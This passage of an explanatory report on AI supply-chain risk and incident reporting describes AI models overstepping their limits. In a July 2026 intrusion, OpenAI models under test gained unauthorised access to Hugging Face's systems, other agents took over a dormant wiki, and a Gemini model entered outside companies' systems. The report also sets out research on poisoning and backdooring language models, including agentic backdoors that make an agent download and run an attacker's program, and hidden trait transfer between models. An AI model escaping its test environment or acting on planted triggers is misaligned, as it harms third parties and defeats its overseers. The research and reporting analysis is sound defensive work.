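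The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. 250 poisoned documents were enough for it to work at every model size, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest one's.

If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. At 0.1 per cent, a share used in earlier work, the figure would be about 155,000. One determined person could write 250 documents. If the number needed is fixed, collecting more text gives the attacker more places to publish and makes the poisoned documents harder to find. An analyst who assumed that the share mattered would instead lower the probability of poisoning each time the developer collected more text.

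The behaviour was narrow, though. Gibberish is easy to measure and of little use to most attackers. The trigger was also artificial, so the clean text contained little about it. The 70 kg dose calculator differs because public code also contains many calculators that handle a missing weight properly. We therefore can't use the figure of 250 to estimate how many bad copies it would take for a model to learn that mistake.

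Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours. They planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. For Llama, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through.

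### From poisoned text to a working agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison only in the pretraining text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

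The table shows how often the finished agent did so at least once in 32 attempts when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned.

| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text that could occur on the victim's computer | Trigger is a rare string that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command (at most 0.06 per cent of samples). They scored about the same as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. The largest model still showed some effect when the poison was only 0.0005 per cent of the text. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the roughly 420,000 in the earlier experiment's 250 documents.

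The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It began to work after the first stage of clean post-training, so a provider that tested only the pretrained model would probably have missed the problem.

In another experiment, by contrast, the largest models retained less of the effect of poisoned data than the smallest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on text that included planted public discussions favouring one of two names. At 65 million parameters and 0.1 per cent poison, the pretrained model's preference for the favoured name rose by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points of that, or about 40 per cent, remained after instruction training. The two largest models retained less than 15 per cent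 of the effect.

These results may be compatible. Instruction training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, so it can dilute a general preference, but there is no reason to expect it to change the model's reaction to a trigger that never appears in the instruction data. If so, an analyst should not use the same survival rate for every kind of flaw.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

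Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In the simplest case, a "teacher" model produces answers and a "student" model learns to imitate them. A developer might expect to keep a bad trait from passing to the student by removing every answer that shows it.

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering training data can fail to stop one model from passing a trait to another. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure and describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. A student model trained on the remaining answers may start naming cats as its favourite animal. This effect is called subliminal learning.

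Most early studies used simple traits such as favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three harder traits, including letter counting, on models with 9 to 35 billion parameters. The training data were answers to unrelated instructions for letter counting and lists of numbers for the other two traits.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
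| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the same model before training |
| Answering in French when the prompt has a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% when the name is male or missing |
| Cheating in a chess game it can't win fairly | Nearly all games | 58.3% | 10.9% for the same model before training |

In the French example, a backdoor passed from one model to another although the data contained no names and no French. However, the French and chess students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens at each step, as well as on the numbers. A company can easily give these probabilities to its own models, but scraped text doesn't contain them. When the team trained a student on the numbers alone, it used 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17 per cent and ended at 8.5 per cent.

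### How much a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, traits passed between models only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. The explanation is that a model stores everything in the same set of parameters, so training it to prefer owls also slightly changes which numbers it tends to pick. When a student that started with the same parameters learns to pick those numbers, its parameters move towards the teacher's, and it picks up some of the preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If teacher and student share a starting point, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, can't move the student further from the teacher. A model with different parameters would need a different adjustment to learn the same numbers.

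In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition, mostly on models with 160 million parameters. They counted a success when a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
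|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't necessary. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5 per cent against 9.3 for its control. This result is still consistent with a weak effect, since most experiments would miss a gain of less than one point.

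The condition gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found transfer this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the effect was less hidden, because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even when they didn't appear in the text. When the team removed those words from the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished between two models of different sizes.

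Nief and colleagues, the main sceptics, found that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues later obtained transfer while training a whole model, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact goes too far. Still, the effect is fragile, and a provider could train on another model's output many times without seeing it.

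### Ten generations

A student model that inherits a trait may pass it on. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter model. Only the first teacher was given any text about owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on number lists from the previous generation.

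The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and to 21.1 per cent by the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

When the team removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, although the trait was still present. The model's internal activity still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding a tenth-generation student's internal shift to the untrained model made that model mention owls, even without the system prompt.

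The rates come from three chains, and the team chose two of them because most of their teachers' output would pass the filter, so the rates are weak evidence about a typical chain. Real developers also mix data from many sources, and nobody knows whether mixing would weaken such a trait or reinforce it.

### When clean data makes a flaw worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data strengthened a flaw. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The team then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, written for other users by a model without the German instruction. This student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

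In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together. The student therefore has no way to distinguish which one goes with the German-speaking teacher. It mostly links the teacher's trait to the task, so the trait doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves only the name as specific to the German-speaking teacher's lists.

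Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the fraction L of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger:

*L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))*

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if the task is identical. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for the student to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3 per cent. The formula is a simplification and can't explain, for instance, why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to teach one of the models the trait without any clean data.

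The team found the same pattern in an image classifier and in a model that took on a 19th-century persona from old bird names. They also tested a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Developers who must train on examples of cheating add an instruction that asks for cheating, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and behaves normally without it. A model trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction. When the team replaced four fifths of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary prompt it stayed at about 4.5 per cent, so the technique worked in normal use, but the model still behaved worse when given the instruction.

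Apart from the small image classifier, these experiments used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers designed the data. They also found that more clean data did weaken the effect when poisoned examples became very rare. Even so, the result is a problem for a provider that buys data from several suppliers and checks each delivery separately, because two deliveries that are harmless alone can create a backdoor together.

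### What reviewers and testers can find

Reviewing data works best for flaws that someone can describe. A provider that knows about the 70 kg assumption can search for it in its training code. Filters also make attacks harder. If a filter caught 99 per cent of planted documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant 25,000.

A reviewer is unlikely to spot a trait hidden in an ordinary-looking list of numbers, and ordinary prose can carry hidden traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model's liking for dolphins passed to a student model through faithful paraphrases of other texts. The student's preference rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when they contradicted the preference. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that training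 data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing ways of preventing subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait to look for.

Only tests of the finished model show how the whole mixture of data has affected it, including the effects of combining datasets and of post-training. The reviews of training data that the EU's Code suggests can't replace these tests. But a test finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger, and the tester usually doesn't know what that is. The owl experiment shows that even removing a system prompt can change a positive result to zero.

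Downstream providers write their own system prompts and connect the model to their own files, so a trigger could be ordinary text that the model's developer never sees. The developer should therefore test under the prompts its customers use, and customers should test again inside their own products. Neither can be sure of finding a backdoor. For the worst ones, it is probably more useful to restrict what an agent can do, for example by preventing it from running downloaded programs without approval.

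### Why origins need to be recorded

When neither the data nor the model's behaviour reveals a flaw, the source of the training data may be the only clue. Suppose a provider discovers that model A cheats on programming tests, and it has already trained models B and C on A's answers. B has the same base model as A, while C has a different one and was trained only on text. The evidence on shared starting points suggests testing B first. Without records, the provider might not know that B's training data included A's answers.

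A useful record would cover each batch of training data and each parent model:

- which model and version wrote the data, under what instructions;
- which base model that writer came from, and what its developers trained it on;
- which filters the data passed through, and how much they removed;
- which other datasets the developer mixed in;
- whether the student learned from text alone or from the writer's probabilities.

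The parent model's own training data belongs on the list because testing the parent isn't enough. Tang and colleagues found that parents with about the same preference for an animal could pass on very different amounts of that preference, depending on where statements about the animal appeared in their training documents. The filter applied to the parent's output also matters. Vo and colleagues trained eight parents that all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent among them, which determined how much data the next model learned from.

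The record should stay outside the training text. If every answer from model A carries a label with A's name, the label could become the trigger, just as "Michael" did. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends tracking origins and testing the model that generated the data, but says only that these measures "may still be effective". None of these experiments tested record-keeping. Record-keeping will fail for much of the web, where nobody labels which pages a model wrote. Lists of software components and scans for malicious files on model hubs can't make up for the missing records, because an inherited tendency is neither a component nor a file. Records are still worth keeping, since they are easy to keep for a company's own models and nobody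 can reconstruct them later.

### From small models to deployed ones

The evidence about commercial models is strongest for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues used the same service and reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, where the effect was more consistent than in open-weight models. These effects therefore occur in commercial models as well as tiny research models, although the trait passed on by subliminal learning was a favourite animal, which is far less serious than a dangerous trait.

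The pretraining evidence covers models of up to 13 billion parameters for attacks that produce gibberish, and up to 4 billion for attacks on working agents. The attack on agents grew stronger with model size, but size may not fully explain the trend. All three agents trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest got 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. These results are too limited to show whether the largest commercial models are more vulnerable or whether their size protects them.

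In both pretraining experiments, the researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker must publish them, wait for a developer to collect them and get them past the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, so this route is plausible, but they didn't test it.

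An analyst can therefore use these results to add a pathway to the list, and to argue that a flaw may survive once it is in the data. The results don't give a probability for the whole pathway. Even the 92.7 per cent figure is the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, with the trigger present each time. Providers could measure some of the missing steps. For example, they could publish a few hundred harmless marked documents, count how many their own filters let through, and check whether a small model trained on the result reacts to the mark.

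## Two incidents at a shared model hub

In the poisoning experiments, researchers planted the flaws themselves and knew where to look. After a real incident, investigators have to work out what went wrong and who was exposed. They had to do this twice in 2026 at Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's downloadable AI models.

### Why one fault can reach many organisations

Anyone can upload models, datasets and small applications to Hugging Face for others to use. The security site CipherWatch counts over 700,000 models and 150,000 datasets there (*Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending*). CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes Hugging Face as basic infrastructure for distributing models worldwide, although the platform has no regulatory mandate.

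A company may fine-tune a model from the hub and upload the result for others to build on, so a fault in the original model can pass to every model derived from it. Developers also use tools that automatically fetch components from public sites, so a changed file can enter a product without anyone deciding to install it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security centre GCSCC, lists these tools among 11 "grey zones" where control or accountability is unclear.

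Taking a bad file off the hub doesn't remove existing copies. In a related example from CEPS, Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but people could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable unreleased model.

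Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it itself. It published a security notice on 16 July. According to the blog post *The Courtesy Regime* by Harmonious Discourse, the intrusion lasted several days and affected the company's live infrastructure and some internal credentials. Hugging Face believed that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent but didn't know which model powered it.

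Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with AI models from commercial providers. Sherman (2026) explains in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

OpenAI publicly disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. It is less clear when OpenAI found out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists, among the questions OpenAI had not answered, how it detected the breach and how long that took. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office, which did not yet have its enforcement powers.

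Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports a list by the security company Penligent of eight matters that OpenAI had not disclosed by 24 July. The two that matter most for the supply chain are what the models accessed and whether they altered any of the public models on the hub. Most of the damage stays with Hugging Face if they only read internal files, but if they changed a popular model, everyone who downloaded it afterwards may be affected.

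Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had also asked for $100 million of computing to help build cyber defences.

OpenAI published a fuller report on 26 August. The Chinese business news site Huxiu reported in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that outside experts had found that OpenAI's team saw unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that investigations of this and similar incidents produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open.

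Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission still had questions in November, four months after the intrusion, and apparently had no reliable count of the incidents.

### What a provider must report, and when

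Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. The time limit, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is only "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the first report. These run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and also apply when the provider has good reason to suspect that the model led to the harm.

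| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider has five times as long to report a death as to report a lasting power failure, probably because a grid failure or a cyber attack can keep spreading while the authorities wait.

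In the first report, the provider gives the dates of the incident, describes the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and identifies the model involved, with evidence of its involvement. The provider also explains how it responded and recommends what the authorities should do. It has to record anything it doesn't know yet. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed.

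The chain of events and the root cause are the most useful parts for pathway analysis, because an analyst can compare them with what the provider had predicted. But providers can reconstruct the chain only if somebody kept records. Signatories acknowledge in the Code's preamble that such information is often scattered, and that some may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. They therefore have to start collecting it beforehand.

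They must also search for incidents in news stories, police reports, research papers and similar sources, and help downstream firms and users report them. The first public sign of the July incident was the victim's own notice. If OpenAI first suspected its models when it read that notice on 16 July, its report to the AI Office was due by 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about the incident. To tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, an outsider would need to know when it first suspected its models and when it filed the report.

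A near miss doesn't trigger a report by itself. Under Commitment 9, providers report data on near misses to the AI Office only as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that elsewhere in the Code, near misses help identify risks and can oblige a provider to reassess its Framework.

The unusual communications in May show the weakness of this arrangement. Before July, OpenAI's staff could have seen them as a near miss, a software fault or nothing important. The AI Office would have heard about them only if the company had already judged them important.

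### Why a similar incident might go unreported

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable depends on whether the Act covers the model and the type of harm.

The doubt about coverage comes from three definitions, which Huxiu sets out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. A company that is still testing a model could therefore argue that it isn't yet that model's provider and owes no report.

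That argument was weak in July, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market and was involved. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much better case for staying silent, even if the damage had been the same.

There are good replies to this argument. MLex (2026) notes that the Act's exemption for research and testing explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, although it is unclear whether a test that spills into real systems counts. The Commission already treats some internal use as placing a model on the market. It told MLex that tests like these might qualify and that it would judge each incident separately. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told MLex that the law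 still applies to an experimental agent that leaves its test environment.

These replies fit the purpose of the Act better, because the exemption makes sense only while an experiment stays contained, but they don't help a company that has five days to decide whether to report. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately was not enough for legal certainty.

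The other doubt is whether the harm qualifies. The definition in Article 3, point 49, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined. A break-in to a company's computers counts only if it leads to one of these harms. Stolen personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but it is harder to make that case for stolen passwords that nobody has used yet, or to place them under any of the other harms.

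The Code's five-day category avoids this difficulty by naming cybersecurity breaches, but the Code can't widen the Act. Huxiu includes Meta's Muse Spark among the models that got into outside systems during tests. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it could argue that only the Act's shorter list binds it.

A second OpenAI case shows how much reporting depends on the company's attitude. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. Hennis finds it hard to match this with any harm in the definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the damage to property was slight. OpenAI filed a serious incident report anyway. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived or which provision it came under.

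Hennis suggests that OpenAI could hardly have interpreted the threshold narrowly just after admitting that it needed to disclose more. The Code also makes filing easier because signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Another company, or OpenAI at a calmer time, might have decided differently.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test.

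The EU's rules are still broader than any American state's. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a reportable incident, with four categories. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the categories require actual harm. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold.

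Arnold and Llerena object that an authority often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until it has the information a report would contain. They propose requiring reports of surprising events and safety failures even when nobody was hurt, with little paperwork for each. Analysts would have to discard many trivial reports, but they can't recover one that was never filed. The EU has a different gap, because providers have to explain the root cause but, as GovAI notes, nobody independent has to check the explanation.

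### The fake OpenAI repository

The second incident was an ordinary crime. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository (a project's page and files) on Hugging Face that posed as an OpenAI tool for removing private information from datasets. According to CipherWatch, the instructions told users to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys programmers use to reach servers and publish code. The repository topped the hub's list of trending projects before Hugging Face removed it. Published accounts differ on whether it was up for 18 hours or about 36.

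The figure usually given for the incident is 244,000, which CipherWatch presents as HiddenLayer's estimate of how many users downloaded and ran the malicious files. But CipherWatch also reports in the same article that the attackers inflated the repository's likes, followers and downloads to push it up the list, so the figure can't be a count of victims.

Even an accurate download count doesn't measure the number of victims. One person may download a project several times, automated systems download files that nobody opens, and some people read a script and decide not to run it. To estimate the number of victims, an analyst would need to know how many different people downloaded the project and how many of them ran the script. If 5 per cent of the downloads came from different people and half of those people ran the script, there were 6,100 victims. If the shares were 50 and 80 per cent,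 there were 97,600. These percentages are invented, but they show how widely the number of victims could vary for the same number of downloads.

The attack's reach also depends on who the victims were, not just how many there were. A student's stolen password may harm nobody else, but thieves who get the publishing key of someone who maintains a popular library can send altered code to everyone who uses it. HiddenLayer also found six similar uploads from another account, so the campaign was larger than one repository.

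The AI Act's reporting duty did not apply to the May theft. The attackers used OpenAI's name but not its models, so OpenAI had no incident of its own to report under Article 55. Hugging Face was the host, not the provider of a model that had caused harm. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may have applied to some victims. But an AI Office that relied on providers' incident reports would have learned about the July intrusion but not the May theft, although both happened at the same link in the supply chain.

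### Finding everyone exposed

A bill of materials lists the components in a product. Software companies already use such lists to find out which of their programs contain a faulty library. A bill of materials for AI also lists models and datasets. Plexal and GCSCC recommend these bills as a defence against both poisoned training data and poisoned models uploaded to a hub.

Suppose Hugging Face discovered that someone had altered a speech-recognition model and that the altered version had been online for two days. With bills of materials, the search for everyone exposed could go like this:

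1. Hugging Face publishes the name of the model and the fingerprint of the altered file. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do.
2. Every company searches its bills for that fingerprint.
3. A company that finds it and has built its own model on the altered file publishes the fingerprint of that model too.
4. The company's customers search their own bills, and the process continues until nobody finds a new match.

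Without the bills, Hugging Face could contact the accounts that had downloaded the file, if it had logged them, but it would not know who had received a copy from someone else.

The search works only if every company along the route keeps a bill. Suppose 60 per cent of companies keep one, and a route runs through three companies: one that fine-tunes the model, one that builds a product on it and one that installs the product. If whether one company keeps a bill is independent of whether the others do, an analyst can follow the whole route in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, of cases. If 90 per cent of companies keep a bill, the analyst can follow it in about 73 per cent of cases.

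Current practice is probably closer to the lower figure, or below it. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop, and 78 per cent said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, but people who attend a workshop on this subject probably know more about their suppliers than most.

Bills could also have helped with the open question from July. A company that had recorded a model's fingerprint in June could compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the hub in August. If the fingerprints matched, nobody had altered the file. A difference might come from tampering or an ordinary update, and the company would need the publisher's digital signature to tell which. Plexal and GCSCC recommend cryptographic checks of this kind to confirm that a model is authentic.

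### What a bill of materials leaves out

A bill of materials would have done little for the victims in May. Someone who tried the fake privacy tool on a laptop never put it into a product, so no product's bill would list it. A bill also wouldn't list stolen passwords, because they aren't components. Even a bill that included the script might have missed the malicious program, because the script downloaded that program from another site only when run. CipherWatch notes that scans of the repository's contents fail for the same reason.

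A bill of materials would be incomplete in several of Plexal and GCSCC's grey zones. Employees use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved, and agents pick up plugins from third parties. A company that reaches a model through an API can list the model's name but can't see its training data or the infrastructure behind it. Outside contractors may label data without leaving a clear record of where it came from.

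Even a complete bill won't reveal some flaws. It can name a training dataset, but it won't show that 250 of the documents in it are poisoned. In the invented case of the dose calculator, the bill for the hospital's program would list its software libraries. It would probably not mention the coding assistant that suggested the 70 kg routine, because the routine became part of the firm's own code once the programmer accepted it. An analyst could find out which firms subscribe to the assistant, but not which of them accepted that routine.

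A bill also doesn't show what a component is used for. The same speech-recognition model might write subtitles in one product and transcribe emergency calls in another, and an analyst with 2,000 matches would want to contact the emergency service first. The people who make the bills could record each component's use, but that would add work and give them more to keep up to date.

Companies also have a reason to keep their bills private, since attackers could use a public list of components to find companies that use a vulnerable one. The search above doesn't require companies to publish their bills. Each company can check its own and tell the hub only whether it found a match and how many customers it has warned. The hub could then estimate a fault's reach better than it can from download counts.

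## Sexualised images made with Grok on X

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Grok posted the results in public, so outsiders could measure much more than they could in Hugging Face's two incidents, where nobody outside the company could count the victims. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so it could see nearly every step between the model and the victim.

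### From a new feature to millions of images

X has been adding Grok's functions to its service since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can mention Grok's account in a conversation, and Grok replies there publicly. In December 2025, Musk announced a feature for editing images on X with one click. Its use surged on 29 December, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

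Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. These counts come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, gives a total of 4.6 million for a period starting two days earlier. If the two counts are comparable, Grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December and 490,000 a day afterwards. The feature seems to have started the rise, and the attention Musk drew to it probably made the rise much larger.

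X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January (some sources say 9 January), and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

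### What the estimates measure

Two other groups examined large numbers of Grok's public images. The research group AI Forensics published early results on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology studied the weeks after the restrictions.

| Source | Material | Result |
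|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised, or 3 million in 11 days |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image, 19 February–27 March | About 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person that a user had explicitly requested |

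Because the Center's sample is large, chance alone would move its estimated total by only about 30,000 images either way. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The estimates depend more on how sexualised images are defined than on sampling error. The Center counted any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear or underwear, and it did not see the users' requests or the original photos. Its 3 million images may therefore include images of invented people, pictures that users edited of themselves and photos that were already sexualised. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Times left men out of its lower figure and assumed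 that the share it found in the first week of January held for all nine days.

AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate age and found that 2 per cent of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. This is compatible with the Center's figure of 0.5 per cent, because the Center counted only sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18, while AI Forensics counted images of young-looking people whatever they were wearing.

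Researchers have to look at the requests to learn about consent. The Guardian reports that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. This is strong evidence that the practice was common, but the sample is too small to estimate a total for X.

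The fall from 65 to 3 per cent does not measure the effect of X's restrictions, because the Delft team used a much narrower definition and had no data from before January. The team found such images throughout the five weeks it studied, so the practice continued despite the restrictions. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person checked them and confirmed 1,526. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the rate from 3.05 to 2.94 per cent.

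That narrow range understates the uncertainty. To look for missed cases, the team checked only 100 of the roughly 47,000 conversations that the AI model had not flagged. If 1 per cent of the unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more cases and the rate would be 4 per cent.

The team had asked X for data in late 2025, using a right that the EU gives researchers, but X refused. The team then collected public conversations through ten accounts of its own, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the platform.

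### Which steps were foreseeable

Fontana and colleagues explain that making and publishing an image like this used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo of the victim, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply could do all of this. For a risk analyst, the pathway still has separate parts, because different safeguards could interrupt them.

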